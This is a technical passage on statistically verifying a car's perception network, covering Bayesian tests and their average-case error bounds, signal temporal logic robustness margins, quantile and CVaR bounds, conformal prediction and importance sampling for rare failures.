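The researchers ran 20 methods on a set of benchmark models, ten times each. Each method's score was the number of samples it needed divided by the number the best method needed on the same model, averaged over all models. ValueTest scored 1.3. The only earlier method they knew to be sound scored 50, even after they reimplemented it to fix a bug and improve its statistics. They report the gain as 50 times fewer samples, but the ratio of the two scores is about 38.

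Confidence sequences account for only part of this gain. The best version of the batch method, with a properly divided δ and Clopper–Pearson intervals, scored 5.9. The same intervals, checked on a planned schedule within the new method, scored 1.6. Most of the improvement over the batch method therefore seems to come from updating the bounds during sampling, which helps the simulator explore the useful parts of the model. The carmaker has no choices to explore, because its input distribution and braking controller already determine a single p. A confidence sequence would give it flexibility, but not a 50-fold saving.

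### Which test to use

A fixed plan is best when there are enough machines to simulate all the runs at once, or when stopping early could save little. It is also the easiest to budget and check.

The two-boundary SPRT is the better choice when runs are slow, arrive one after another, and p is probably outside the indifference region. Unlike the e-value test, it also limits the chance of rejecting a good network. If p is about 0.995, the carmaker needs roughly 1,450 fewer runs on average than with the fixed plan, or about 109 fewer hours on one machine at 4.5 minutes per run. The carmaker should set the lower edge of the indifference region at 0.99 and cap the number of runs.

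An anytime-valid test, based on an e-value or a confidence sequence, suits a campaign that might be interrupted or extended, or one whose managers will watch the results and want to stop when the results look good. An e-value takes less computation for a single threshold, while a confidence sequence is useful if the carmaker also needs an estimate of p.

The carmaker has to choose between the 459-run plan and an e-value before the first run. If it starts with the 459-run plan and switches to an e-value after the first violation, a bad network has two chances to pass, and the total error probability can be as high as 2%.

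## Bayesian tests and what their error bounds mean

The methods described so far limit how often a procedure reaches a wrong conclusion over many campaigns. Bayesian methods instead give the probability that p is above 0.99 for the network under test. They need a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each value of p was before the first run, and the meaning of their error bounds depends on this prior.

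### From prior to posterior

That distribution is the prior. The usual choice is a Beta distribution, whose density at p is proportional to

p^(a−1) · (1−p)^(b−1).

The positive numbers a and b set the shape of the prior density. Setting a = b = 1 gives the uniform prior, which treats all values of p as equally plausible. A larger a shifts probability towards p = 1, and a larger b shifts it towards p = 0.

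If each run passes with probability p, a sequence of n verdicts with k passes has probability p^k · (1−p)^(n−k). Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior density by this probability and rescales the product to integrate to 1. The resulting posterior is again a Beta distribution, with parameters a + k and b + n − k. Each pass adds 1 to a and each violation adds 1 to b, so a prior works like a record of earlier runs.

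For the campaign in which 996 of 1,000 runs passed, a uniform prior gives a beta posterior with parameters 997 and 5, which puts the probability that p is above 0.99 at about 97%. The classical calculation gave a 2.9% chance of four or fewer violations at p = 0.99. These results are close because, under a uniform prior, the posterior probability that p is below θ equals the classical probability of so few violations at p = θ in a campaign with one more run. The carmaker would therefore reach a posterior probability of 99% after 458 runs without a violation, compared with 459 under the classical zero-failure rule, so a uniform prior alone saves only one run.

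### Two Bayesian algorithms

According to Zuliani's survey, Jha and colleagues brought Bayesian testing into statistical model checking in 2009. In *Bayesian Statistical Model Checking with Application to Stateflow/Simulink Verification* (2013), Zuliani, Platzer and Clarke derived error bounds for that test and added an estimation algorithm.

The test uses the Bayes factor, B, which is the probability of the observed verdicts if p > θ, divided by their probability if p < θ. Each hypothesis covers a range of values of p, so each of these probabilities is an average over that range, weighted by the prior. The user chooses a threshold T, such as 1,000. After every run the algorithm recomputes B, accepts the system if B is above T, rejects it if B is below 1/T, and otherwise simulates another run.

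B is the posterior odds that p is above θ divided by the prior odds, which is easy to compute with a Beta prior. It therefore measures only how far the runs have shifted the odds. Zuliani and colleagues prove that the probability of a wrong verdict is at most 1/T for any prior, and point out that the test needs no indifference region, unlike the sequential probability ratio test.

For estimation, the user chooses a half-width ε and a coverage, such as 99%. After every run, the algorithm centres an interval of width 2ε on the posterior mean, (a + k)/(a + b + n). If the interval extends below 0 or above 1, the algorithm shifts it back inside that range. The algorithm stops once the posterior probability of the interval exceeds the coverage.

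### The fuel-controller experiment

The researchers tried both algorithms on a model that comes with Simulink, a simulation program common in the car industry. It models a petrol engine's fuel controller, which keeps the ratio of air to fuel near 14.6 and compensates if one sensor fails. If two or more fail at once, it shuts the engine down. The researchers added random one-second faults to three sensors. A run passed if, within 100 seconds, the fuel flow never stayed at zero for a full second.

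The table shows the results for θ = 0.99 and T = 1,000, and for estimation with a half-width of 0.01 and 99% coverage.

| Mean seconds between faults, per sensor | Estimate of p | Verdict on p ≥ 0.99 | Runs for the verdict | Runs for the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 7, 8 | 0.356 | rejected | 2 | 15,205 |
| 10, 8, 9 | 0.853 | rejected | 8 | 8,331 |
| 20, 10, 20 | 0.984 | rejected | 1,626 | 1,121 |
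| 30, 30, 30 | 0.996 | accepted | 239 | 227 |

The test took longest when p was close to θ, while estimation took longest when p was near the middle of its range. Simulation took almost all the computing time. Calculating the Bayes factors took about one second of the 3,995 seconds for the 1,626 runs.

Zuliani and colleagues compare the last column with the 23,026 runs required by the Chernoff–Hoeffding bound. The comparison suggests a hundredfold reduction in runs in the most reliable setting. The figure of 23,026 comes from the one-sided formula, which uses ln(1/δ). A two-sided interval requires ln(2/δ), which gives 26,492 runs and would make the reduction look even larger.

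However, little of the saving comes from Bayesian statistics. The 227 runs contained no violation, so the algorithm returned the interval from 0.98 to 1. The posterior probability that p was below 0.98 was 0.98^228, just under 1%. The classical zero-failure rule supports the claim p ≥ 0.98 at 99% confidence after 228 clean runs. The Chernoff–Hoeffding bound requires far more runs because it is loose near p = 1. For the least reliable setting, the Bayesian algorithm used 15,205 runs, compared with about 16,700 for a Clopper–Pearson plan that works for every p.

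### Where the 239 runs come from

The 239 runs also contained no violation. With a uniform density and n clean runs, the posterior probability that p is below 0.99 is 0.99^(n+1). The prior odds that p is above 0.99 are 0.01 to 0.99, or 1 to 99, so

B = 99 × (1 − 0.99^(n+1)) / 0.99^(n+1).

This is 995 after 238 runs and 1,006 after 239, when it first exceeds T.

At that point, 0.99^240 is 9.0%, so the posterior probability that the controller meets the requirement is 91%, not the 99.9% a reader would probably expect from T = 1,000. The 99.9% figure is correct only if the two hypotheses were equally likely at the start, because then the posterior odds equal B. The researchers did assume this, but a prior that is uniform from 0 to 1 gives p > 0.99 a probability of only 1%. To make the hypotheses equally likely, the prior must put half its weight between 0.99 and 1, and its density then jumps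 by a factor of 99 at 0.99.

The classical rule requires 688 clean runs for 99.9% confidence. With a plain uniform prior, 687 are enough for a posterior probability of 99.9%. The equal odds therefore account for nearly all of the reduction to 239.

### An average over bad systems

A system whose p is just below 0.99 should fail the test, yet it passes 239 runs in a row 9.1% of the time. That is about 90 times the stated maximum of 0.1%.

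The proof of the bound explains the discrepancy. As in Wald's test, every sequence of verdicts that leads to acceptance is at least T times as probable if p > θ as if p < θ, so the probability of wrong acceptance is at most 1/T. This argument is correct even when the test checks for acceptance after every run. But "the probability if p < θ" is an average over all bad systems, weighted by the prior.

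| True p | Chance of 239 passes in a row |
|---|---|
| just below 0.99 | 9.1% |
| 0.985 | 2.7% |
| 0.98 | 0.8% |
| 0.97 | 0.07% |
| 0.95 | 0.0005% |
| average over a uniform density from 0 to 0.99 | 0.04% |

The average is low because a uniform density puts most of its weight on systems that fail often. Half of the bad systems violate their requirement in more than half of all runs, which makes them easy for any test to reject. The chance of accepting a bad system exceeds 0.1% only when p is above about 0.9715, and less than 2% of the bad systems are in that range.

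The table covers only the first opportunity to accept. The test also accepts at run 400 after one violation, or at run 545 after two. If p is 0.99, the total chance of acceptance is 13% by run 400 and 16% by run 545, and it keeps rising with more runs.

The carmaker allows an error probability of 1%, so it might set T to 100. The test would then accept its network after 69 clean runs. A network at the threshold completes 69 clean runs half the time, and one with p = 0.98, which violates the contract twice as often as the requirement allows, does so a quarter of the time. To reduce the threshold network's chance of passing this way to about 1%, the carmaker would need T = 9,801, which requires 458 clean runs.

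An indifference region does not solve this problem. *SReach* (2014), a tool for checking systems that combine continuous motion, discrete switches and chance, offers a Bayes factor test with such a region. Suppose the carmaker uses a region from 0.99 to 0.995, with a uniform density on each side and equal odds. At T = 100, a network could pass after 62 clean runs, seven fewer than before, because the test still averages over the bad systems. Wald's test avoids this averaging by comparing two single values of p.

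### How other researchers describe the bound

Reijsbergen, de Boer and colleagues (2014) warn in *On Hypothesis Testing for Statistical Model Checking* that the prior affects the correctness of the Bayesian test as well as its speed. The theorem still holds for any prior, with the same limit of 1/T, but that limit applies to an average that the prior defines.

Reijsbergen and colleagues also sort tests by whether they give a wrong verdict, give no verdict or need a very long campaign when p is close to the threshold θ. The Bayes factor test needs no indifference region only because its error bound gives little weight to wrong verdicts near θ.

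*Bayesian Statistical Model Checking for Multi-agent Systems using HyperPCTL\** (Das and Prabhakar, 2022) extends the test to properties of several robots moving at once. Its correctness theorem states the error bounds for each individual model, but a bound on the average error does not support that claim. Das and Prabhakar report that their method needs fewer samples than the sequential probability ratio test at the same confidence, although the two methods define confidence differently. They also found that changing the Beta prior had little effect on verification time, which does not show how the prior affects errors.

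Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026) state in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* that the Bayes factor is a valid e-value if the null hypothesis is the prior-weighted mixture of all the bad values. They distinguish this from validity for each bad value separately, which is strictly stronger and requires a different construction.

### Errors of the interval algorithm

The difference between average and worst-case error also matters for intervals. None of the tools that Budde and colleagues surveyed uses a Bayesian method by default.

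With a uniform prior, the Bayesian interval algorithm exceeds its nominal error rate by much less than the test does. Suppose p is just below 0.98, and the half-width and coverage are the same as in the fuel-controller study. The algorithm returns the interval from 0.98 to 1, which excludes p, after 227 runs with no violations, 329 with one, or 417 with two. These three outcomes have a total probability of 2.1%, about twice the nominal 1%, and later stopping points add more. Some of the excess comes from stopping as soon as the interval looks good enough, which causes the same problem for classical intervals.

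Zuliani and colleagues give a much lower error bound for this algorithm, 0.02% for the interval from 0.98 to 1. Like the bound for the test, it is an average over p. It applies to an interval fixed in advance, but the algorithm chooses its interval from the data. If p is drawn from the prior, the overall chance of a miss is at most 1%.

### When the average is the right quantity

A Bayesian can reply that few decision-makers are asking about the worst case. Suppose a carmaker screens 1,000 candidate networks, of which 10 have p = 0.9999 and 990 have a p just below 0.99. With the 459-run plan, about 10 good networks and about 10 bad ones pass. The plan meets its error bound because it accepts only 1% of the bad networks, but about half of the accepted networks are bad. A posterior probability that uses the true proportions as its prior would show this.

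The average also leads directly to a decision rule, given by Polson and colleagues, that minimises the expected loss. The carmaker should accept a network once B reaches the prior odds that the network is bad, multiplied by the ratio of the loss from accepting a bad network to the loss from rejecting a good one. If one candidate in ten is good, the prior odds that a network is bad are 9 to 1. If the loss from a wrong acceptance is 50 times the loss from a wrong rejection, the threshold is 9 × 50 = 450.

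This reply depends on a prior that describes the networks actually tested, which a uniform density doesn't. Engineers work on a network until they think it will pass, so most of the bad networks that reach the final test are probably only slightly bad, and the uniform density gives very little weight to those. Accepting a network with p = 0.9899 does little harm compared with accepting one with p = 0.99, but the test with T = 100 also accepts a quarter of the networks with p = 0.98, and that is a real difference in safety.

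A bound on the average error suits a team choosing which of many candidates to develop further, particularly if it has records of how earlier candidates performed. It also suits a company that bears the consequences of both kinds of error itself. A bound on the worst-case error suits a claim to outsiders who may not share the prior, or a test of a single network whose developers had a strong incentive to make it barely pass. The carmaker's requirement of 99% confidence is a worst-case requirement, so a Bayes factor of 100 does not meet it.

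Engineers can still use a Bayesian stopping rule for a worst-case claim if they calculate its real error rate. They can add up the binomial probabilities of all the ways to pass at p = θ, and raise T until the total is at most δ. They also have to cap the number of runs, because otherwise the total keeps growing.

### Priors from earlier versions of a component

A carmaker that has tested ten versions of a network has information about the eleventh that a uniform prior leaves out. Zuliani and colleagues found that informative priors generally reduced the number of runs needed. With a prior concentrated around the true p, the fuel controller needed 201 runs to pass instead of 239. They obtained that prior by first running their estimation algorithm on the same model, and the 201 runs don't include the ones used for estimation.

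The saving is also modest because the Bayes factor divides out the prior odds, including any increase from earlier evidence that the network is probably good. A team that wants that evidence to count in full has to base its decision on the posterior probability.

Suppose the previous version passed all 2,000 of its runs. If the carmaker treats these as runs of the new version, the prior is a Beta distribution with parameters 2,001 and 1. The probability that p is below 0.99 is then about two in a billion, and the retrained network passes before it has been simulated. This is clearly wrong, since retraining can change p.

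The carmaker could discount the old evidence by counting each run as a tenth of a run. The prior parameters become 201 and 1, and the new version needs 258 clean runs for a posterior probability of 99%, 200 fewer than without the old evidence. But if retraining has lowered p to just below 0.99, the new network still has a 7.5% chance of passing all 258 runs. The carmaker can't tell from the old runs whether a tenth is the right discount.

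A mixture of priors describes the situation more directly, and Zuliani and colleagues note that mixtures of Beta distributions can approximate any prior well. The carmaker might believe there is a 90% chance that the old record still applies and a 10% chance that retraining has damaged the network. If it spreads the 10% uniformly over all values of p, nine clean runs are enough for a posterior probability of 99%. If it assumes that a damaged network has p = 0.98, it needs 122 clean runs. Both priors give damage a 10% chance. Under the first, most damaged networks are so bad that a few runs will expose them, but a network with p = 0.98 passes nine runs 83% of the time.

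The most useful evidence for such a prior is therefore a record of how much p changed in earlier retrainings, including versions that the carmaker never released. A record of only released versions leaves out the failures that matter most for the prior. Ten versions are also too few to show how often rare damage occurs. If one retraining in 20 causes serious damage, ten in a row will show none 60% of the time.

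Zuliani and colleagues argue that enough data will eventually overcome a moderately wrong prior, but that no amount can raise the probability of values to which the prior gave zero probability. A campaign that stops after nine runs collects too little data to overcome a wrong prior. The carmaker should fix the prior in its plan before the first run, and report the chance of acceptance at p = 0.99 next to the posterior probability. For the discounted prior, those figures would be 7.5% and 99%.

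## Measuring margins instead of pass or fail

The methods so far reduce each run to pass or fail, so a run with a worst error of 9.9% counts the same as one with a worst error of 1%. Engineers can tell such runs apart by also recording the margin by which each run meets or violates the contract.

### Signal temporal logic and the robustness value

In signal temporal logic (STL), the basic statements, called predicates, compare a measured quantity with a threshold, as those in the carmaker's formula already do. Besides a verdict, STL gives each run a robustness value, ρ, which is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. A value of zero is inconclusive, according to *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026). *On the Robustness of Temporal Properties for Stochastic Models* (2013) reports that engineers had already applied STL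 robustness to analogue circuits and systems biology.

The definition is recursive, so the value of a long formula follows from the values of its parts. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, give rules equivalent to these:

| Formula | Robustness value at time t |
|---|---|
| predicate g ≥ 0 | the value of g at t |
| not φ | −ρ(φ) at t |
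| φ and ψ | the smaller of ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ) at t |
| φ or ψ | the larger of ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ) at t |
| always[a,b] φ | the smallest ρ(φ) between t+a and t+b |
| eventually[a,b] φ | the largest ρ(φ) between t+a and t+b |
| φ until[a,b] ψ | for each moment u between t+a and t+b, take the smaller of ρ(ψ) at u and the lowest ρ(φ) from t to u; the value is the largest of these results |

The carmaker's contract contains an if-then statement, which is equivalent to "not the assumption, or the guarantee". Its value in each frame is therefore the larger of the guarantee's margin and the negative of the assumption's margin. The guarantee's margin is 0.1·d − |e − d|, and the assumption's margin is the smaller of d − 5 and 80 − d. Rated weather is either true or false, so its margin is plus or minus infinity, and it doesn't affect the result when true. The table below shows the calculation for a five-frame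 run in rated weather, with distances in metres.

| Time (s) | True distance d | Estimate e | Guarantee's margin | Assumption's margin | Value of the frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 42 | 2.0 | 35 | 2.0 |
| 2.5 | 30 | 32.4 | 0.6 | 25 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 20 | 20.5 | 1.5 | 15 | 1.5 |
| 7.5 | 10 | 10.45 | 0.55 | 5 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 4.6 | 5.5 | −0.44 | −0.4 | 0.4 |

"Always" takes the smallest value in the last column, so the run passes with a robustness value of 0.4 m. If the true distances stay the same, an extra error of less than 0.4 m in any or all of the estimates can't make the run fail. However, the 0.4 m is the numerical version of a vacuous pass. It comes from the last frame, where the estimate is inaccurate but the contract doesn't apply, and it measures how far the gap is outside the assumption's range.

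Suppose a formula uses "until" to require that the estimate stay accurate until the car's speed falls below 0.5 m/s. At three successive moments, the accuracy margins are 0.6, 0.5 and −0.2, and the speed margins are −3, 0.1 and 0.4. Taking the smallest of each moment's speed margin and the accuracy margins up to and including that moment gives −3, 0.1 and −0.2. The formula's value is the largest of these, 0.1. The definition in *RTAMT* (2020), a monitoring tool, leaves out the first and last accuracy margins each time, which changes the value to 0.4. The carmaker's formula doesn't use "until", but a team whose formula does should record which definition its tool follows.

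*SENTIL* (2026), a newer monitor, produced the same robustness values as RTAMT on all five formulas in a comparison. It keeps only as much of the signal in memory as the formula's longest time limit requires.

### Near misses and misleading margins

Two networks can each pass all 459 runs even though the largest error is 7% for one and 9.9% for the other. They get the same verdict, but a slightly dirtier lens might make the second network fail. *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) points out that runs with large margins are much less likely to become violations when noise or other disturbances affect the system. Search methods also look for failures by following shrinking margins.

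The units of a margin affect how frames rank but not whether the margin is positive or negative. Among the frames in the short run above where the contract applies, the guarantee's margin in metres is smallest at 10 m. As a percentage of the distance, it is smallest at 30 m, where the error is 8% and leaves 2 percentage points. Margins in metres are also biased against short distances, because even a perfect estimate at 10 m has a margin of only 1 m.

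The carmaker therefore scores each run as 10 minus the largest percentage error in any frame where the assumption holds. A score of 2 means the largest error in those frames was 8%. Scoring runs this way also removes the problem with the last frame.

Margins are harder to scale when a formula combines different quantities. Lindemann and colleagues tested a neural controller that balances a pole on a cart, with limits of 0.2 radians on the pole's angle and 4.5 on the cart's position. The robustness value is the smaller of the two margins. The angle's margin can never exceed 0.2, so the position has no effect unless the cart comes within 0.2 of its limit. Dividing each margin by its own limit would put them on a common scale.

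The minimum also reflects only the worst instant. A run scores −1 whether an 11% error lasts one frame or the full ten seconds. The braking controller might handle the first case but brake too late in the second. The carmaker can record the number of violating frames as well.

Averages over many runs can mislead too. If 90% of runs score 6 and 10% score −10, the mean is 4.4, but the network violates its contract ten times as often as the requirement allows. For this reason, Cleaveland and colleagues warn against judging safety by average performance.

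If the carmaker still wants the mean, Hoeffding's inequality can bound it, provided the scores have a known range. The interval's half-width is the half-width for proportions multiplied by the length of that range. If the carmaker counts every error above 100% as 100%, the scores lie between −90 and 10. With 1,000 runs at 99% confidence, the half-width is 5.1 points, about half the 10% tolerance.

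### The smallest of 459 values

For a safety contract, it is more useful to know the score that nearly all runs reach. The 1% quantile separates the worst 1% of runs from the rest, and the smallest score in a campaign can serve as a lower bound on it. The smallest score exceeds the 1% quantile only if the score of every run in the campaign does, and the chance of this is below 1% for 459 runs, as in the violation-free plan. We can therefore say with 99% confidence that at least 99% of all runs score no lower than the smallest of the 459 scores.

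*A Scenario Approach to Risk-Aware Safety-Critical System Verification* (Akella, Ahmadi and Ames, 2022) derives the same rule from scenario optimisation, a method for making decisions that must satisfy randomly sampled constraints. The rule holds for any distribution of scores and any number of variables in the simulation.

If the smallest score is positive, the network passes the 459-run plan and the carmaker can also state a margin. With a smallest score of 2, the carmaker can claim that the error stays within 8% in at least 99% of runs. If the smallest score is −2, the network fails the plan, but the carmaker can still claim an error within 12% in at least 99% of runs. That may help if the braking controller can tolerate 12%. A count of violations supports a claim only about the tolerance the carmaker chose in advance.

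A lower bound set by the smallest of 459 scores depends heavily on one unlucky run. The carmaker can instead use the second smallest of 662 scores or the third smallest of 838, the same campaign sizes as for one or two permitted violations, but it has to choose the rank before the campaign. *Risk-Aware Robotics* (2024) describes bounds on both sides of a quantile. Among 459 scores, the 11th smallest is an upper bound on the 1% quantile, also at 99% confidence. A large difference between the smallest and the 11th smallest shows that the campaign has not measured the quantile precisely.

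Akella and colleagues tested their rule on three simulated robots that had to reach their goals within 30 seconds while staying at least 0.15 m apart. They wanted a score that at least 97.25% of runs would reach, with an error probability of one in a million. This required 496 runs, and they used 500. The lowest score in those runs was 0.0103, and only 0.13% of 20,000 further runs scored lower.

They then repeated the procedure 50 times, and the bound was correct each time. At most 1.14% of runs fell below it, well under the permitted 2.75%. But the bound varied greatly, with a low of −2.26, so one campaign could support a claim of safety while another on the same system could not. With six robots, 500 runs were again enough, and at most 1.46% of runs fell below the bound.

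(The printed robustness formula swaps "always" and "eventually". It would require a robot to be at its goal the whole time, and the robots to be far enough apart only once. The accompanying text describes the intended requirement correctly.)

### A band around the whole distribution

The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, or DKW, bounds every quantile at once. For any score x, the engineers compute the fraction of runs that scored x or less. With probability at least 1−δ, this fraction is within

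ε = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

of the true probability for every x at the same time. The formula is the Chernoff–Hoeffding bound solved for ε, but here it covers the whole distribution and not just one proportion. The carmaker can look at the results first and then decide which quantiles to report.

With 10,000 runs at 95% confidence, ε is 0.0136, so the 10% quantile lies between the 865th and the 1,136th smallest scores. But the band gives no lower bound on the 1% quantile, because it allows up to 1.36% of all runs to score arbitrarily far below the smallest observed score.

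Bringing ε below 0.01 would take 18,445 runs, as many as estimating a single proportion that closely, because the band also has to allow for the larger scatter of fractions near one half. A bound for the 1% quantile alone makes much better use of the same 10,000 runs, since the 84th smallest score is a valid lower bound at 95% confidence.

Budde and colleagues recommend DKW for bounding means because its intervals remain useful even if the assumed range of scores is much too wide. Their second paper, *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025), extends DKW to other quantities. They knew of no earlier statistical model checker that went beyond means.

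One of these quantities is the conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, which is the average score of the worst runs. For the worst fraction s, let v be the s-quantile, P the probability of a score below v, and m the average of those lower scores. Then

CVaR = ( P·m + (s − P)·v ) / s.

The second term matters when many runs score exactly v and only some of them belong to the worst fraction.

Suppose two networks each violate the contract in 0.5% of runs, and the next-worst 0.5% of runs score exactly 1. Both networks have a pass rate of p = 0.995 and a 1% quantile of 1. The violations score −2 for one network and −60 for the other, corresponding to errors of 12% and 70%. The average of the worst 1% is −0.5 for the first and −29.5 for the second. The pass rate and the quantile don't capture this difference, which matters a great deal for the safety of anyone in the car.

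Budde and colleagues added quantiles and CVaR to their tool MODES and tried them on three benchmark models. One, a coupon-collecting model, has 17 billion states.

| Model | Runs | 30% quantile | Interval | Average of worst 30% | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| coupon | 100 | 10 | 9 to 11 | 8.90 | 4.56 to 10.14 |
| coupon | 1,000 | 10 | 10 to 11 | 8.71 | 7.28 to 9.21 |
| leader_sync | 100 | 1 | 1 to 1 | 1.00 | 0.55 to 1.00 |
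| embedded | 100 | 0.13 | 0.10 to 0.20 | – | none |
| embedded | 1,000 | 0.17 | 0.15 to 0.19 | – | none |

The researchers chose the 30% quantile, which suits the method. With 100 runs at 95% confidence, the band could not have bounded any quantile below 13.6% from below. For the "embedded" model, MODES gave no interval for the average because it could not find a lower limit on the scores. (The paper does print estimates of this average, 0.35 and 0.33, but they equal the overall means and exceed the 30% quantiles, which is impossible for an average of the lowest scores.)

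Bounding the average of the worst runs requires a lower limit on scores, because a small fraction of runs could have extremely low scores without appearing in the sample. DKW allows for such runs by placing a fraction ε of all runs at the limit. With 10,000 runs, this lowers the carmaker's bound for the worst 5% by roughly 25 points. For the worst 1%, the bound is −90, the lowest possible score, regardless of the sampled scores. The carmaker can report an estimate of the worst-1% average, but no useful guarantee.

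An estimate can still help engineers choose between networks. Cleaveland and colleagues trained six controllers to steer a one-tenth-scale racing car through a hallway using 21 laser distance readings. They simulated each controller 50,000 times with each of three sensor models. In one model, five readings failed at random for the whole run. In another, a neural network trained on real sensor data generated the readings.

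With the failing sensors, controller 4 looked best on the 10% quantile, with a bound of −0.026 m compared with −0.030 m for controller 6. On the average of the worst 10%, controller 4 fell to third place, at −0.106 m, and controller 6 came first, at −0.078 m. With the more realistic sensor model, controller 6 was best on both measures and controller 4 came fourth. The average of the worst runs had given an early sign of this weakness. (The printed formula for bounding this average mixes two conventions. With the paper's setting, it would average the worst 90% of runs instead of the worst 10%.)

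### Conformal bounds on the next run

Conformal prediction uses the scores of earlier runs to bound the score of the next one. Suppose the carmaker has simulated 99 runs and is about to simulate another. All 100 runs come from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to have the lowest score. The new run therefore has at most a 1% chance of scoring below all 99 earlier ones. Lindemann and colleagues show that a bound at this level needs at least 99 earlier runs.

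The guarantee from 99 runs is weaker than the one from 459. The 1% accounts for randomness in both the earlier runs and the new run, so it is an average over campaigns. In 37% of campaigns with 99 runs (0.99^99), the true share of runs above the smallest score is less than 99%. A carmaker that certifies a network once and then sells a million cars depends on that one campaign, so it needs the stronger guarantee.

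Lindemann and colleagues call this stronger form a calibration-conditional guarantee and give two simple formulas for it. To cover 99% of runs with 99% confidence, the formula based on Hoeffding's inequality requires about 23,000 runs. The formula designed for small failure probabilities requires about 2,600. The exact calculation again gives 459 runs.

In their experiment with the pole and cart, Lindemann and colleagues computed a lower bound that the next run's margin should reach with 95% probability. They repeated the experiment 500 times for each sample size. With 100, 300 and 500 earlier runs, the next run's margin reached the bound in 95.0%, 95.6% and 95.2% of the repetitions. The average bound was about 0.113 in all three cases, so the controller kept clearly within its limits. However, 0.113 is 56% of the angle limit and only 2.5% of the position limit, so the bound alone doesn't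 show how safe the cart's position was.

Conformal prediction can also work while a system is running. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes a method that predicts a system's next states, surrounds them with a conformal error margin, and computes the lowest robustness value within that margin. If this value is negative, a safety override takes control.

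All the bounds in this section require the new runs to come from the same distribution as the old ones. *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification* (2026) describes a case where they did not. The study used 1,000 synthetic images to calibrate 90% prediction regions for a network that estimates a spacecraft's position and orientation, then tested the regions on two sets of real images. For one version of the network, the regions contained the true orientation only 9–13% of the time on one set and 21–27% on the other. *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (2026) calls this kind of failure silent, because the regions still look normal, so an engineer who sees only them can't tell that they miss the true value too often.

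## Rare failures and maps across operating conditions

The carmaker's contract allows one violating run in a hundred, so a few hundred or a few thousand runs can check it. If a requirement instead allows at most one run in a million to end in a collision, plain sampling is too slow, and engineers need methods that produce failures more often and then correct the estimate for the increased rate. A single failure probability doesn't show under which conditions failures occur, so engineers also need a map of the network's reliability across rain, sun angle and distance.

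### The cost of plain sampling

Let q be the probability of the failure. Over many campaigns of n runs, the observed fraction of failures has a standard deviation of √(q(1−q)/n). Dividing by q gives the relative error, which for small q is about

1/√(nq).

A relative error of 10% requires about 100 failures, and the expected number of failures in n runs is nq. For q = 10⁻⁶, that means 10⁸ runs, or 856 years on one machine at 4.5 minutes per run. Showing only that q is below 10⁻⁶, at 99% confidence, still takes 4.6 million runs without a failure.

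More machines allow more runs, but the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs. Viswanadha and colleagues ran five simulators in parallel and completed 2.7 to 5 times as many runs in half an hour. Their confidence intervals shrank to between 44% and 61% of the original width.

*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) calls a method efficient if the number of runs needed for a given relative error grows no faster than a power of log(1/q), where q is the failure probability. As q falls from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶, log(1/q) doubles, while plain sampling needs a thousand times as many runs.

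### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws scenes from a proposal distribution, in which failures are more common than in the input distribution. Each run's weight is the probability density of its scene under the input distribution divided by its density under the proposal. The estimate of q is the sum of the weights of the failing runs, divided by n. On average it equals q, as long as the proposal can produce every scene in which a failure is possible.

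Suppose that one scene in 1,000 has a low sun over a wet road, that 1% of these scenes end in a collision, and that no other scenes do. Then q is 10⁻⁵. The carmaker uses a proposal that draws a low-sun scene half the time.

| | Low sun, wet road | All other scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Share in the input distribution | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| Share in the proposal | 50% | 50% |
| Weight of a run | 0.002 | 1.998 |
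| Expected runs out of 20,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Expected collisions | 100 | 0 |

With 100 collisions, the estimate is 100 × 0.002 / 20,000 = 10⁻⁵. Its relative error is about 10%, and plain sampling would need ten million runs to match that.

This saving depends on the carmaker knowing where the failures are. Suppose the network also overlooks some white trailers, which causes a collision in one in 50,000 of the other scenes. The true q is now about 3 × 10⁻⁵. The 10,000 runs in other scenes contain 0.2 such collisions on average, so 82% of campaigns contain none. These campaigns still give an estimate of about 10⁻⁵ with a reported error of 10%. The true q is more than twice the upper end of a typical 99% interval from the normal approximation, which runs from 0.74 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.26 × 10⁻⁵.

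The estimate is still correct on average, because a single trailer collision has a weight of 1.998 and raises the result to about 11 × 10⁻⁵. But a team that sees no such collision has no sign that anything is wrong, since all its observed failures have the same small weight. Over repeated campaigns, the true relative error is about 150%, slightly worse than the 130% of plain sampling with 20,000 runs. Arief and colleagues warn that general-purpose methods for black-box systems can underestimate q in this way without being caught by standard diagnostic checks.

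Computing an exact bound for each kind of scene, with δ split equally between the two, reveals the problem. 10,000 runs without a collision show only that the failure rate in other scenes is below 5.3 in 10,000. The carmaker can therefore only claim that the overall q is below about 5.4 in 10,000, 54 times the reported estimate.

Arief and colleagues propose estimating an upper bound on q instead of q itself. A neural network learns a region of scenes that contains all the failures, and importance sampling then estimates the probability of this larger region. If the learned region is too large, the bound is loose but still correct. The proof that the region misses no failure requires failures to be monotone, meaning that if a scene causes a failure, so must every scene that is at least as high on every coordinate. Camera failures caused by glare are not monotone, because glare gets worse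 as the sun sinks towards the horizon and disappears once the sun has set.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting leaves the input distribution unchanged and reaches a rare failure through a series of less rare steps. For a collision, the carmaker can set decreasing levels of the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed), ending at zero, when the collision occurs. The probability of a collision is then the probability of reaching the first level, multiplied by the probability of reaching each later level given that the previous one was reached.

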